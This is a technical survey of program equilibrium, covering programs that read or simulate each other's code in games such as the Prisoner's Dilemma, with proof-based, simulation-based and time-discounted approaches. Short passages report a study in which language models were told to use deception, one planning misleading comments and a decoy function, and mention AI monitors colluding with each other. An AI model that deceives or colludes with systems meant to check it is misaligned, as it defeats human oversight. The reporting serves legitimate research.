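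| Partial cooperation | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot and 1/6 EBot | 1 | 11/18 |
| Full defection | DefectBot; 2/3 DefectBot and 1/3 OBot | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria. CooperateBot can be common as long as the rest of the mixture punishes defectors. For example, against a mixture of 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DupocBot, DefectBot earns 4 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 3, which is no more than a cooperator earns. ProbeBot also punishes DefectBot but can't replace DupocBot entirely, because OBot exploits it. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so ProbeBot cooperates with OBot, but OBot defects against ProbeBot.

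To see which equilibria a population might reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated replicator dynamics, in which a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. They started from 1,000 randomly chosen populations, and all ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every run, and CooperateBot and ProbeBot both survived with it in 955 of them.

If DupocBot finds the proofs in the two open matches, both programs in each match cooperate. There are then five components instead of three, and 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation, while the other 41 are still at full defection when the simulation ends. The fully cooperative component has to shrink, although Duclaux and colleagues describe it as unchanged. EBot would now earn 4 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3, or about 3.67, against a mixture of 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DupocBot, so that mixture is no longer an equilibrium,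 though DupocBot against itself still is.

The results also depend on which programs are included. Under the original assumption about the open matches, adding CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against DupocBot lowers the share of populations that reach full cooperation from 100% to 97.5%. The payoffs in all these simulations also leave out the computation needed to search for proofs, and this omission favours DupocBot.

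### Partial information about the opponent

Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only a list of possible opponents with probabilities, because AI agents often know little about one another. In their motivating example, AI systems are supposed to check each other, so cooperation between them would be collusion. Each program cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the list removes. For each α from 0.5 to 1, full cooperation is an equilibrium at every tested level of transparency at or above a threshold, and every simulated population reaches it at those levels. The threshold is 0.48 when α is 0.8 and programs that behave alike are hard to tell apart. When α is 1, only full transparency is enough. These thresholds also assume that DupocBot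 doesn't find the proofs in the open matches. If it does, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but for the higher values of α, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency and disappear again before transparency becomes high.

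## Limits and charges on computing time

DupocBot always answers because it limits the length of the proofs it considers. The rules of a game can achieve the same for every program by limiting running time. Players may then use any language, and the organiser doesn't have to check in advance whether a program halts. Howard pointed out in 1988 that programs that simulate each other would need such a limit, set in seconds or program steps.

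### Simulators with a step limit

Howard first imagines a fixed time limit, with some programs running on fast computers and others on slow ones. A fast program has time to simulate a slow one and copy its action, which Howard calls TAT-FOR-TAT. The slow program then earns 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Howard compares the slow program's position to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million pounds in a box only if it expected the player to open just that box.

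A slow program can store the fast program's text, cooperate with the fast program and with exact copies of itself, and defect against all other programs. Slow programs written this way by different authors then defect against each other, but all cooperate with the fast program.

Howard's other version has no clock and requires only that every program eventually stops. Call the simulator in this version SimBot(N):

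1. Run the opponent on SimBot(N)'s text for at most N steps.
2. If the opponent has chosen an action by then, copy it.
3. Otherwise, defect.

SimBot(N) always halts. Opponents that don't randomise can't exploit it, because it cooperates only after a simulation in which the opponent cooperated. A larger N lets it predict more opponents. Howard concludes that programs form a hierarchy in which each can be forecast by some other program, but no "godlike" program is superior to all the rest.

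No program that always halts can copy every opponent correctly, because an opponent like ReverseBot can run it and then play the opposite action.

The claim that every program has a predictor is also true, but raising N isn't always enough. For example, a program could read its opponent's text as a number, count up to that number and then defect. If SimBot's text contains N in ordinary digits, the text encodes a number larger than N, so the count outlasts the simulation however large N is. A predictor can instead store this program's text and, on recognising it, run the program without a limit, which is safe because the program always halts.

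Two SimBots defect against each other, even if they are exact copies. When SimBot(N) plays SimBot(M), where M is at least N, SimBot(M) can answer within N steps only if its simulation of SimBot(N) ends first. That simulation would have to contain a complete run of SimBot(M), which is impossible, so SimBot(N) reaches its limit and defects. SimBot(M) then either copies this defection or reaches its own limit and defects too. A fixed limit ends the simulation regress but doesn't produce cooperation, whereas simulations that stop at random can do both.

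### Fortnow's charge for each step

With a deadline, an answer that has full value after 60 minutes may be worth nothing after 61. Fortnow considers this unrealistic and instead reduces payoffs gradually over time, much as economists value a dollar next year at slightly less than a dollar today.

Players in Fortnow's model may submit any Turing machine, and each program receives the text of both programs. The base game has two players and no negative payoffs. For a fixed number δ between 0 and 1, a program that takes t steps to choose an action earns its player the usual payoff multiplied by δ^t. In the full rules below, program 1 plays a₁ after t₁ steps, program 2 plays a₂ after t₂ steps, and u₁ and u₂ are the base game's payoffs.

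| Which programs choose an action | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both | δ^t₁ × u₁(a₁, a₂) | δ^t₂ × u₂(a₁, a₂) |
| Only program 1 | δ^t₁ × the highest payoff a₁ can give | 0 |
| Only program 2 | 0 | δ^t₂ × the highest payoff a₂ can give |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Fortnow discounts each player's payoff only for their own program's running time, so that a player isn't punished for the other's slow program. Fortnow suggests a discount factor δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹² per step for current technology. A billion steps then reduce the payoff by about 0.1%, and a trillion steps reduce it by about 63%.

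A payoff of zero for a program that never halts fits this scheme, since δ^t approaches zero as t grows. The referee can also calculate a player's payoff to any desired accuracy without knowing whether the player's program will halt, because a program still running after t steps can earn its player at most δ^t times the largest payoff in the table.

The *other* player's payoff remains undecidable. Suppose player 1's program cooperates immediately and player 2's program is still running. Player 1 gets 0 if player 2's program eventually defects and almost 3 if it never answers. No algorithm can always determine which will happen.

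### Why simulating a deviator is safe

Fortnow proves a folk theorem for this model using programs that simulate an opponent only when its text is unexpected. Before submitting a program, each player picks a random string of n bits and writes it into the text. The program then does the following:

1. Compare the opponent's text with the expected program, ignoring the part that holds the random string.
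2. If they match, combine the two strings and play this player's part of an agreed plan.
3. If they don't match, run the opponent's program on the two actual texts. When it chooses an action, play whatever reply is worst for that opponent.

The last step could run forever, but only if the deviator's program also runs forever, and then both players get 0. This includes the case where the deviator's program simulates the program that is simulating it. The program therefore doesn't protect its owner against an opponent who is willing to get 0, but equilibrium only requires that the deviator gain nothing by deviating. If both players submit the expected programs, neither program starts a simulation.

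Since the punisher knows the deviator's action, it can punish more severely than Tennenholtz's programs, as in the earlier coin game. The most a deviator can earn is

max over a of min over s of u(a, s),

where a is the deviator's action, s is the punisher's reply and u is the deviator's payoff. (Fortnow calls this level the pure minimax. The printed formulas let the punisher choose first and swap the two players' payoffs, but the programs punish as described here.) In our Prisoner's Dilemma, the level is still 1.

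The random strings let the players correlate their actions. The programs combine the strings with XOR, which gives 0 where two bits are equal and 1 where they differ, so 01 and 11 give 10. As in the jointly controlled lottery, neither player can bias the result.

In the game where each player fights or relinquishes, the plan could be for player 1 to fight alone on 00, 01 and 10, and for player 2 to fight alone on 11. Before the charge for time, player 1 then earns 7.5 on average and player 2 earns 2.5, both above the punishment level of 2. If player 2 submitted a program that read player 1's string before choosing an action, the difference in its text would trigger the punishment. The programs also take equally long for every string, so the charge for time is the same for each.

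### Why the theorem needs room above the punishment level

Fortnow's theorem covers every plan that gives each player at least the punishment level on average. For any ε greater than 0, there is a δ below 1 for which some equilibrium gives both players payoffs within ε of the plan's. The payoffs may not match exactly because reading and combining the texts takes time, and because there are more possible probability distributions than programs. The equilibrium is exact, so no player can gain even slightly by deviating.

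The theorem also requires that some outcome give each player more than their punishment level. Fortnow shows why with this game, in which player 1 chooses the row.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 can always get 1 by playing Up, and no outcome gives player 1 more. Suppose the players want average payoffs of 1 and 3, which they could get by tossing a shared coin between Up with Left and Down with Right. Reading the other program's text and combining the strings takes time, which is charged, so player 1 would get slightly less than 1 and would do better by playing Up immediately. So in equilibrium, player 1's program can't spend time reading player 2's text, and it can't punish player 2. Player 2 then does best by always playing Left, and player 1 replies with Up. The payoffs are close to 1 and 5 instead of 1 and 3.

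A player with something to lose will accept the small reduction in payoff from reading the other player's program. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation after t steps earns each player 3δ^t, compared with at most 1 for deviating. With Fortnow's suggested δ, cooperating remains better for up to about a trillion steps.

Any charge for computing time, however small, breaks some other equilibria. Two DupocBots cooperate at large k, but both spend time searching for a proof. A player who switches to CooperateBot still gets cooperation from the other DupocBot and saves nearly all of that time, so the two DupocBots are no longer in equilibrium. Fortnow's programs don't have this problem, because they compare texts and would punish a player who switched to CooperateBot.

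### The largest-integer game

In another of Fortnow's games, each player names an integer. The player with the larger number gets 100, and a tie gives each player 50. This game has no Nash equilibrium, even if players can randomize, because a player can always name a number large enough to beat the other's choice almost every time. According to Fortnow, the earlier models of program equilibrium don't produce one either.

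The charge for time makes an equilibrium possible. Both players submit a program that outputs 1 if the opponent's source code is the expected text. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and outputs its result plus one. Two such programs tie at 1 and earn slightly less than 50 each. A deviator's program either runs forever or outputs a number that the other program beats, and the deviator earns 0 in both cases. The game needs no largest permitted number, because the other program outputs its number after the deviator's program has finished.

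Discounting also matters in games where a good move is hard to find. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) study a game in which Alice names an integer and Bob wins if he can factor it. Traditional game theory predicts that Bob always wins, because it ignores computing time. When payoffs fall with computing time, the difficulty of factoring determines whether there is an equilibrium in which Alice has a winning strategy.

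### Costly computation without shared source code

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, develop a more general theory of costly computation. Players again choose Turing machines, but the machines don't read each other's code. A player's payoff can depend in any way on the actions and on the complexity of every player's machine. Complexity can mean running time, memory, program length or the use of random numbers.

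Halpern and Pass's theory also has to deal with machines that never halt. Their 2008 paper, *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, allows only machines that halt with probability 1, a condition that no algorithm can check in general. The 2014 version also allows machines that may not halt and assigns a special symbol as their output when they don't, so the payoff function can treat failure to answer like any other action.

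Their opening example is a game for one player, who sees a large odd number and guesses whether it is prime. A correct guess pays $2, a wrong guess costs $1,000 and declining to guess pays $1. The player should always work out the answer if computation is free, but should decline if it costs more than the extra dollar earned by a correct guess.

Charging for computation can also remove equilibria. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the charge for a program that randomises is slightly higher than for one that always plays the same move. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising and carries a lower charge, so no equilibrium contains a program that randomises. But no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium either, because at least one player could switch and win. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if there is no charge for randomising and the players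 mix over a finite set of programs, provided the game's probabilities and payoffs are computable.

In other games, the charge makes cooperation possible. When players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma for a known number of rounds, tit-for-tat normally fails because a player gains by defecting in the last round. But a program has to count rounds to know which one is last, and counting takes memory. In Halpern and Pass's version, defecting in the last round gains 2 points, and payoffs shrink by a constant factor each round. With a factor of 0.9 and 50 rounds, the gain is worth about 0.01 points. Any larger charge for memory makes it an equilibrium for both players to use tit-for-tat.

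These theories lower a player's payoff for the computation used to run a program, but not for the computation used to find a good one. Halpern and Pass assume that players already know how much running each machine would lower their payoff and which machine is best, and acknowledge that working this out would take computation. The same is true of Fortnow's players.

### A tournament with a ten-second limit

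In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's source code. The 21 entries, written in the programming language Scheme, each played every other entry once. The organiser stopped any program that had not answered after ten seconds. The stopped program received the payoff for cooperating, and its opponent received the payoff for facing a defector.

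Under this rule, a program always does better by defecting in time than by failing to answer, and it earns no more when its opponent times out than when its opponent defects. By contrast, Fortnow's rule gives a defector a payoff of 4 when the other program never answers, so it could reward a program for making a careless simulator run forever.

*Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three entries ignored their opponents' source code and chose at random. The winner, which favoured defection, scored 39, and the next two scored 38 and 36. Random programs are hard to simulate usefully, because one may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the actual game.

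A single run of the tournament was also a poor measure of skill. Three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28. When a commenter repeated the tournament 100 times and averaged the results, the original winner dropped to third place with a mean of 34.95. A program that was meant to imitate its opponents, but had defected against all of them in the original run, came second with 36.15.

Quinn's entry had the best average, 37.08. It cooperated with the three CooperateBots and waited nine seconds before defecting against everyone else. Quinn explained that an opponent that simulated the program twice would run out of time and score 0 instead of 1. The wait didn't raise Quinn's own score, but it lowered a rival's, which matters in a tournament that ranks players.

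A gradual charge would make this trick much less effective. At a billion steps per second and Fortnow's suggested δ, nine seconds of computing would reduce Quinn's payoff by about 0.9%. An opponent that simulated Quinn twice would lose about 1.8% of its payoff instead of all of it.

Several entrants wrote programs that simulated the opponent, but stopped and defected if it took too long. These programs followed nearly the same rule as SimBot(N), but with a limit in seconds instead of steps.

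One commenter argued that the time limit makes everything decidable in practice. This is true for the organiser, who can run each program for ten seconds and record the result. But a player's program also has only ten seconds, so it can't fully simulate an opponent that uses its whole allowance. Another commenter asked whether a language with only primitive recursion, such as LOOP, would help. The reply was that programs in such a language couldn't simulate arbitrary valid code.

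### Language models as readers of programs

A reader can also try to predict a program without running it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used a benchmark called SPARC to test how well language models do this. It contains 239 Python programs, averaging 76 lines, from a public library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers found the correct answers by running the programs.

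One version of the test had comments removed and the programs' names disguised, and another had nearly all names replaced with meaningless strings. The most accurate of the twelve models, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 87.6% on the original programs, 88.0% on the first disguised version and 84.2% on the second, so the models were not just recognising famous strategies by name. Asking a model to reason step by step often improved its accuracy a great deal. Mistral Small, for example, rose from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original programs.

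These scores are hard to compare with guessing, because the paper doesn't report how many programs cooperate throughout. The models did worse on the 85 programs that use random numbers, but for some of those the correct label depends on chance. For example, a program that cooperates with probability 0.9 in each round cooperates in all ten only about 35% of the time.

### Language models as players

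Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, two copies of the model received each other's previous programs and the results so far. Each copy wrote a plan and turned it into Python code, which played ten rounds and could read the opponent's current program during play. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times, using the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a small grid.

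Each player had one of three goals: maximise the score, maximise it cooperatively, or maximise it using deception where useful. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the resulting strategies. The cooperative players mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. The deceptive players attempted exploitation most often and used feints more than the others, but they didn't earn substantially more than their opponents.

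One deceptive player noticed that its opponent in the coin game followed a simple greedy rule. It wrote a program that used this rule to predict the opponent's next move and then chose the best reply. The program applied a stored copy of the rule instead of running the opponent's current code, so there was no risk of the two programs simulating each other endlessly. The player had also planned to include misleading comments and a decoy function, but the final code contains neither.

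The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when the models had seen earlier programs and could adapt while writing the next one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to past moves and don't need to read code.

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with *similar* opponents, without agreeing on a text in advance. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, these programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, whereas two differently worded CliqueBots would always defect against each other. But the matches didn't test whether a defector could exploit the programs. The instructions suggested that a program could cooperate with opponents whose code is very short, which would include DefectBot.

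The paper doesn't specify a time limit for the programs or a payoff for a program that never returns a move. The instructions suggest parsing the opponent's code, which avoids the regress, but the programs could still contain endless loops. The benchmark doesn't test for non-termination because its labels come from programs that finished ten rounds.

High scores on SPARC are consistent with Rice's theorem, which allows a method to be correct for most or even all programs in a library. The benchmark's question is also decidable for programs that halt, since running ten rounds answers it.

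The programs in the library also weren't written to fool the reader, whereas programs in a program game may be. If a language model always gives an answer and doesn't randomise, a program like ReverseBot can run the model on the program's own text and do the opposite of what the model predicts, however well the model did on the benchmark.

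## Simulation that stops at random

Two SimBots defect against each other because a run that reaches its step limit defects. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld replaces the fixed limit with a random stop and makes the last run cooperate. Oesterheld calls the program εGroundedFairBot. Call it GroundedBot(ε) for short:

1. With probability ε, cooperate without running the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on GroundedBot's text and copy its action.

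ε is a small positive number, such as 0.01. If ε were 0, the program would be MirrorBot. The program never looks for a proof, unlike FairBot. Oesterheld compares it to tit-for-tat, because it "starts" by cooperating and otherwise copies the opponent's action in the previous run.

### Why two copies halt

When two GroundedBots play, each run stops with probability ε and otherwise starts one more run. The probability of more than n runs, counting the first, is (1 − ε)^n, because all of the first n must continue. This probability shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the program halts with probability 1. The average number of runs is 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the average is 100 runs, and the chance of more than 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

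The last run cooperates and every other run copies it, so both players cooperate. An endless series of runs is conceivable but has probability zero.

The two programs can use different values of ε, and one value can be 0. For example, MirrorBot and GroundedBot cooperate with each other, although only every second run has a chance to stop.

Filan finds it wasteful that a smaller ε makes the two programs simulate each other for longer without producing new information. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a clever compiler could detect this pattern and skip most of the runs. In this match, it could even determine in advance that the answer will be "cooperate".

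### How small ε must be

Suppose player 1 submits GroundedBot(ε) and player 2 submits a program that cooperates with probability p when it receives GroundedBot's text. The simulated run and the actual run receive the same text, so p is the same in both. GroundedBot therefore cooperates with probability

c = ε + (1 − ε)p.

In our Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 1 point, plus 3 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 for cooperating. Player 2's average payoff is therefore

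1 + 3c − p = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is less than 2/3, this payoff rises with p, so player 2 does best by always cooperating, which earns 3. Constant defection earns 1 + 3ε. The payoff is linear in p, so a program that randomises earns an amount between these two. With ε = 0.01, DefectBot earns 1.03 and a program that tosses a fair coin earns 2.015.

At ε = 2/3, every program earns 3 against GroundedBot, so neither player gains by switching programs. Above 2/3, DefectBot earns more than 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium exactly when both players' values of ε are at most 2/3 and at least one is positive.

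DefectBot can exploit GroundedBot, because GroundedBot cooperates with it with probability ε. In their matches, GroundedBot averages 1 − ε and DefectBot averages 1 + 3ε. A smaller ε reduces GroundedBot's loss but makes matches between copies of GroundedBot take longer.

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes a similar scheme in which the player, rather than the program, randomises. The player picks from a list that starts with CooperateBot and ProbeBot. Each later program runs its opponent on the text of the program before it and copies the result. Suppose each program is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before. An opponent that defects against one program gains 1 point but loses 3 against the next, so defection brings no net gain if 3(1 − ε) is at least 1. This means ε can be at most 2/3, the same limit as before.

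The list also gives a reason to cooperate with CooperateBot, as GroundedBot does. A program that exploits CooperateBot will do badly against ProbeBot, which matters if the opponent's author may have used such a list. Filan points out that in real tournaments a CooperateBot is more likely to be the work of someone who hasn't thought much about the game.

### What a single run tests

GroundedBot uses its opponent's text only to run it. It tests a behavioural property, the action that the opponent plays in one sampled run against GroundedBot. It therefore treats programs the same way if they are equally likely to cooperate with it, even if they are written differently or in different programming languages.

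Copying the opponent's action from one simulated run is enough to make GroundedBot's probability of cooperating rise with the opponent's probability p. One run is not enough to determine p, and the opponent may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the match, but the equilibrium doesn't require an accurate prediction in every match.

An unexploitable program that always answers must defect against some program that behaves exactly as it does. GroundedBot cooperates with every program that behaves as it does, but it can be exploited and may fail to answer some opponents.

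A program can also be run when its behavior can't be proved. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, whose output may be difficult or impossible to predict by proof.

### Opponents that never halt

The random stop ends only GroundedBot's own runs. If the opponent loops forever when given GroundedBot's text, GroundedBot also runs forever with probability 1 − ε.

If a program that never answers counts as defecting, an endless loop averages 1 + 3ε against GroundedBot, the same as DefectBot. The equilibrium calculation still holds if p is redefined as the probability that the opponent halts and cooperates.

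BudgetBot, from *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, is SimBot with a limit of one second instead of N steps. A time limit would also keep GroundedBot from getting stuck, but two copies would then occasionally defect. If ε is 0.01 and the limit allows 1,000 nested runs, each program defects about once in 23,000 matches. A player could gain slightly less than 0.0001 points by switching to CooperateBot, so the pair is no longer exactly in equilibrium.

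### Three or more players

With three players, the obvious extension is for each program to stop with probability ε and otherwise run both opponents. Each run then starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. This is more than one if ε is below 1/2, so new runs can appear faster than old ones finish.

Let h be the probability that a run eventually finishes. A run finishes if it stops at once or if both of its simulations finish, so

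h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions for h are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that h can't exceed ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.1, the program halts only one time in nine. If ε is at least 1/2, it halts with probability 1, but it ignores its opponents at least half the time.

In some games with more than two players, programs can sustain cooperation by each running just one opponent. Suppose each of three players can either cooperate, which gives everyone 1 point, including themselves, or defect, which keeps 2 points for themselves. Each program cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise picks one of the other players at random, runs that player's program and copies the result. If player 1 instead defects with probability q, each of the others defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). Player 1 gains q on average by defecting but loses twice that probability,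 so cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3.

This works because the players can punish a defector without finding out who defected first. Cooper and colleagues give another game in which they do need to find out:

- Players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 points, including themselves, or keep 8 points.
- Player 1 can do nothing or move 3 points from one of these players to the other.

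Player 2 gains five points by defecting. To make this unprofitable, player 3 has to defect in return, which costs player 2 three points, and player 1 has to take away another three. But if player 1 runs only player 3's program and finds that it defects, player 1 can't tell which of them to punish, because player 3 might just be punishing player 2.

### Shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same random sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. Each program finds the first number below ε and uses its position in the sequence as the current round of an imaginary repeated game. It then runs all the programs, including itself, in every earlier round.

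Suppose ε = 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The third number is the first below 0.1, so each program is in round 3 and does the following:

1. Run every program on the sequence starting at 0.04. These runs are in round 1, so they choose an action without running anything.
2. Run every program on the sequence starting at 0.35. These runs are in round 2, so they first simulate round 1.
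3. Choose an action for round 3 based on the actions in rounds 1 and 2.

Each simulation is in an earlier round than the run that started it, so the process ends if the sequence contains a number below ε, which happens with probability 1. A simulated run has no information about how many numbers are missing from the start of its sequence, so it can't determine whether it is in the actual match. The players are in effect playing a repeated game in which each round has probability ε of being the last.

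Programs can now respond to the whole history of the imaginary game, including their own past actions, whereas the original GroundedBot responds only to the opponent's last action. In the game with transfers, player 1 can therefore see who defected first.

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so for small ε the average running time is infinite, even though the programs halt with probability 1. But most of these runs are repeats, since with n players there are only n different runs in each round. If a program stores their results and can choose its action quickly once it has the history, its average running time is at most polynomial in 1/ε.

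With shared random numbers, these programs can reach any payoffs that the players could produce with correlated strategies, as long as each player gets *more* than their threat point. This includes correlated payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs can't produce. The programs can punish a player whose program reads private random numbers, so that no one gains an advantage by using them.

The players have to agree on where the shared numbers come from. Filan considers this a serious drawback, since there are many public sources to choose from. Oesterheld accepts that it is a disadvantage compared with the original GroundedBot. If players choose different values of ε, the programs still halt but no longer match a repeated game exactly.

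Players could also generate the shared sequence themselves. Each writes a random string into their program, and the programs combine the strings, as in Fortnow's folk theorem. But finite strings can produce only finitely many sequences, so there must be a last possible round. A program that recognised this round could safely defect, because no simulation would take place in it. Cooper and colleagues hope long strings would make this too hard to exploit.

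### Private random numbers

If each program has only its own random sequence, it can still pass that sequence to everything it simulates, and the programs still halt with probability 1. But two programs may simulate different histories, and neither history has to match what the players actually do. One player may detect a deviation that another misses, which makes joint punishment unreliable.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who share 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. When pirate 1 defects, the other two can prevent this outcome only if both hire lawyers, and then everyone gets 9.

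Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. The decision depends on the random number immediately after the first one below ε. All the runs that a given program simulates receive this same number, so simulating more rounds doesn't help to detect the defection. Each of the other pirates detects it with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 actually does. Even if both always hire a lawyer when they detect it, both do so only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 then averages

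9 × 9/16 + (14 × 3/4 + 10 × 1/4) × 7/16 = 10.75,

which is more than 10. The other possible punishment, defecting in return, leaves pirate 1 with about 10.66. So full cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs.

The same reasoning gives a general test. Suppose a player deviates from the target strategy with probability q, and each of the other players independently switches with probability q to a punishment that can depend on the deviation. The target can be an equilibrium only if some set of punishments makes every deviation unprofitable for every q. Cooper and colleagues also prove that the target's payoffs are achievable if each deviation lowers the player's payoff by at least a fixed multiple of q.

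The lack of coordination doesn't matter if each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. In such games, programs with private random numbers can reach any payoffs that players can produce by randomising independently, as long as each player gets more than their threat point. The game with transfers is one example, and full cooperation is an equilibrium there if ε is below 1/6. Our Prisoner's Dilemma is another, so these programs can reach the earlier payoffs of 2.25 and 3.25.

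### What other simulators can reach

Programs that run an opponent several times can sometimes do better. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending it doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then keep all $6, or return $4 and keep $2. The players want player 1 to send the money and player 2 to return $4.

If player 2 keeps everything with a small probability q, it gains about 4q on average. If player 1 detects this with probability q and then keeps the $3, player 2 loses only about 2q on average. The programs described so far therefore can't sustain the exchange.

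But suppose player 2 submits a program that simply returns $4, and player 1's program runs it twice with independent random numbers. Player 1 sends the money only if both runs return $4. If player 2 switches to a program that keeps everything with probability q, player 2 averages

(1 − q)² × (2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

which is never more than 2. Two independent runs are safe here because player 2's program doesn't run anything. If both programs ran each other twice, the number of runs could again grow without limit.

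Cooper and colleagues prove that even this wider class of programs can't achieve full cooperation between the pirates without shared random numbers. Programs in the class use other players' programs only by running them against the submitted programs or against other programs in the class. They can't run them against a program like CliqueBot, because the result could reveal an opponent's exact wording. The proof also excludes programs that punish a deviation by looping forever.

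Tennenholtz's programs can achieve full cooperation between the pirates because, if one program's text changes, the other two both detect it and always punish together. Simulation tolerates changes in wording, but without shared random numbers it can't reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Nobody has yet determined exactly which payoffs it can reach.

### Simulation against proof search

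Duclaux and colleagues point out that a finished simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program did. In a 2022 note, Oesterheld shows that GroundedBot also cooperates with agents that search for proofs.

Let P be the statement "GroundedBot cooperates with FairBot". If Peano Arithmetic proves P, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, P is true, because GroundedBot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove □P → P, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. FairBot finds this proof, and both programs cooperate.

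Peano Arithmetic has no coin tosses, so Oesterheld treats GroundedBot's random choices as an input string of bits. With ε = 1/8, for example, GroundedBot cooperates immediately if the first three bits are all 0 and otherwise runs its opponent. The proof only has to cover these two cases.

The note omits the length limit that makes FairBot a program. DupocBot(k) always halts, so GroundedBot can run it to the end, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem supports the same argument for large k.

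The proof is simpler for CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. This implication follows directly from GroundedBot's definition, because GroundedBot never defects against an opponent that always cooperates with it.

PrudentBot needs a small change because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and GroundedBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version instead requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and GroundedBot then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With θ = 99.5%, for example, PrudentBot cooperates with GroundedBot(0.001) but defects against GroundedBot(0.01).

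## Turing machines and finite automata as players

The programs described so far follow rules designed for program games. Researchers have also studied the wider question of how well any computable player can do, first with unlimited resources and then with very few. The models differ in what a player sees of its opponent.

| Model | What a player sees | Limit on the player |
|---|---|---|
| Turing machines playing a single game | The opponent's source code | None |
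| Turing machines playing a game with several moves or rounds | The opponent's past moves | None |
| Finite automata playing a repeated game | The opponent's past moves, as far as the automaton's state records them | Number of states |
| Finite automata deciding when to stop | Neither code nor moves, only that another round has begun | Number of states |
| Turing machines with few internal states | The opponent's past moves | Number of states |

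### No machine is rational against every machine

Suppose a player wants a program that always plays a best response to the opposing program's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DefectBot does this, because defecting is the best response to both actions. This standard treats the opponent's action as fixed, even though that action can depend on the player's program text. Against CliqueBot, DefectBot plays a best response and earns 1, while a second CliqueBot would earn 3.

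Finding a best response is harder when it depends on the opponent's action. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, and Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, argued that no machine can find one against every opponent. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, presents the argument with games such as the Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to choose the same action but disagree about which.

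| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Each machine reads the other's source code. Each player has a default action, which counts as the player's choice if the machine never outputs an action.

If both defaults are b, MirrorBot always plays a best response. It runs the opponent and copies its action, which is a best response in this game. If the opponent never outputs an action, neither does MirrorBot, and both players play the default action b. Rubinstein notes that a machine that always plays a best response exists whenever the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium.

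Now suppose that player 1's default is a and player 2's is b. Take any machine m for player 1, and let player 2 submit a contrarian program that runs m on the contrarian's own text and then plays the action that m did not choose. There are three cases:

- If m plays a, the contrarian plays b.
- If m plays b, the contrarian plays a.
- If m never answers, the contrarian never answers either, and the defaults are a and b.

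The actions differ in every case, so m earns 0 and would have earned more with its other action. The contrarian works like ReverseBot, except that it doesn't need m to halt.

Anderlini shows that the impossibility remains even if all the machines are trying to optimise, so it doesn't depend on self-defeating opponents like the contrarian, which also earns 0. This is unsurprising given Matching Pennies, where two programs that don't randomise can't both play best responses. Anderlini attributes the impossibility to the fact that no machine can always determine whether its opponent is rational.

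### Rationality on a restricted domain

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, replies that players who know each other's algorithms can act rationally if they play only games from a natural class of solvable games, and only against opponents who also use rational algorithms. Each player can then play a best response, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

Algorithms can also be rational on many other domains (collections of games and opposing algorithms), but Canning proves that no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

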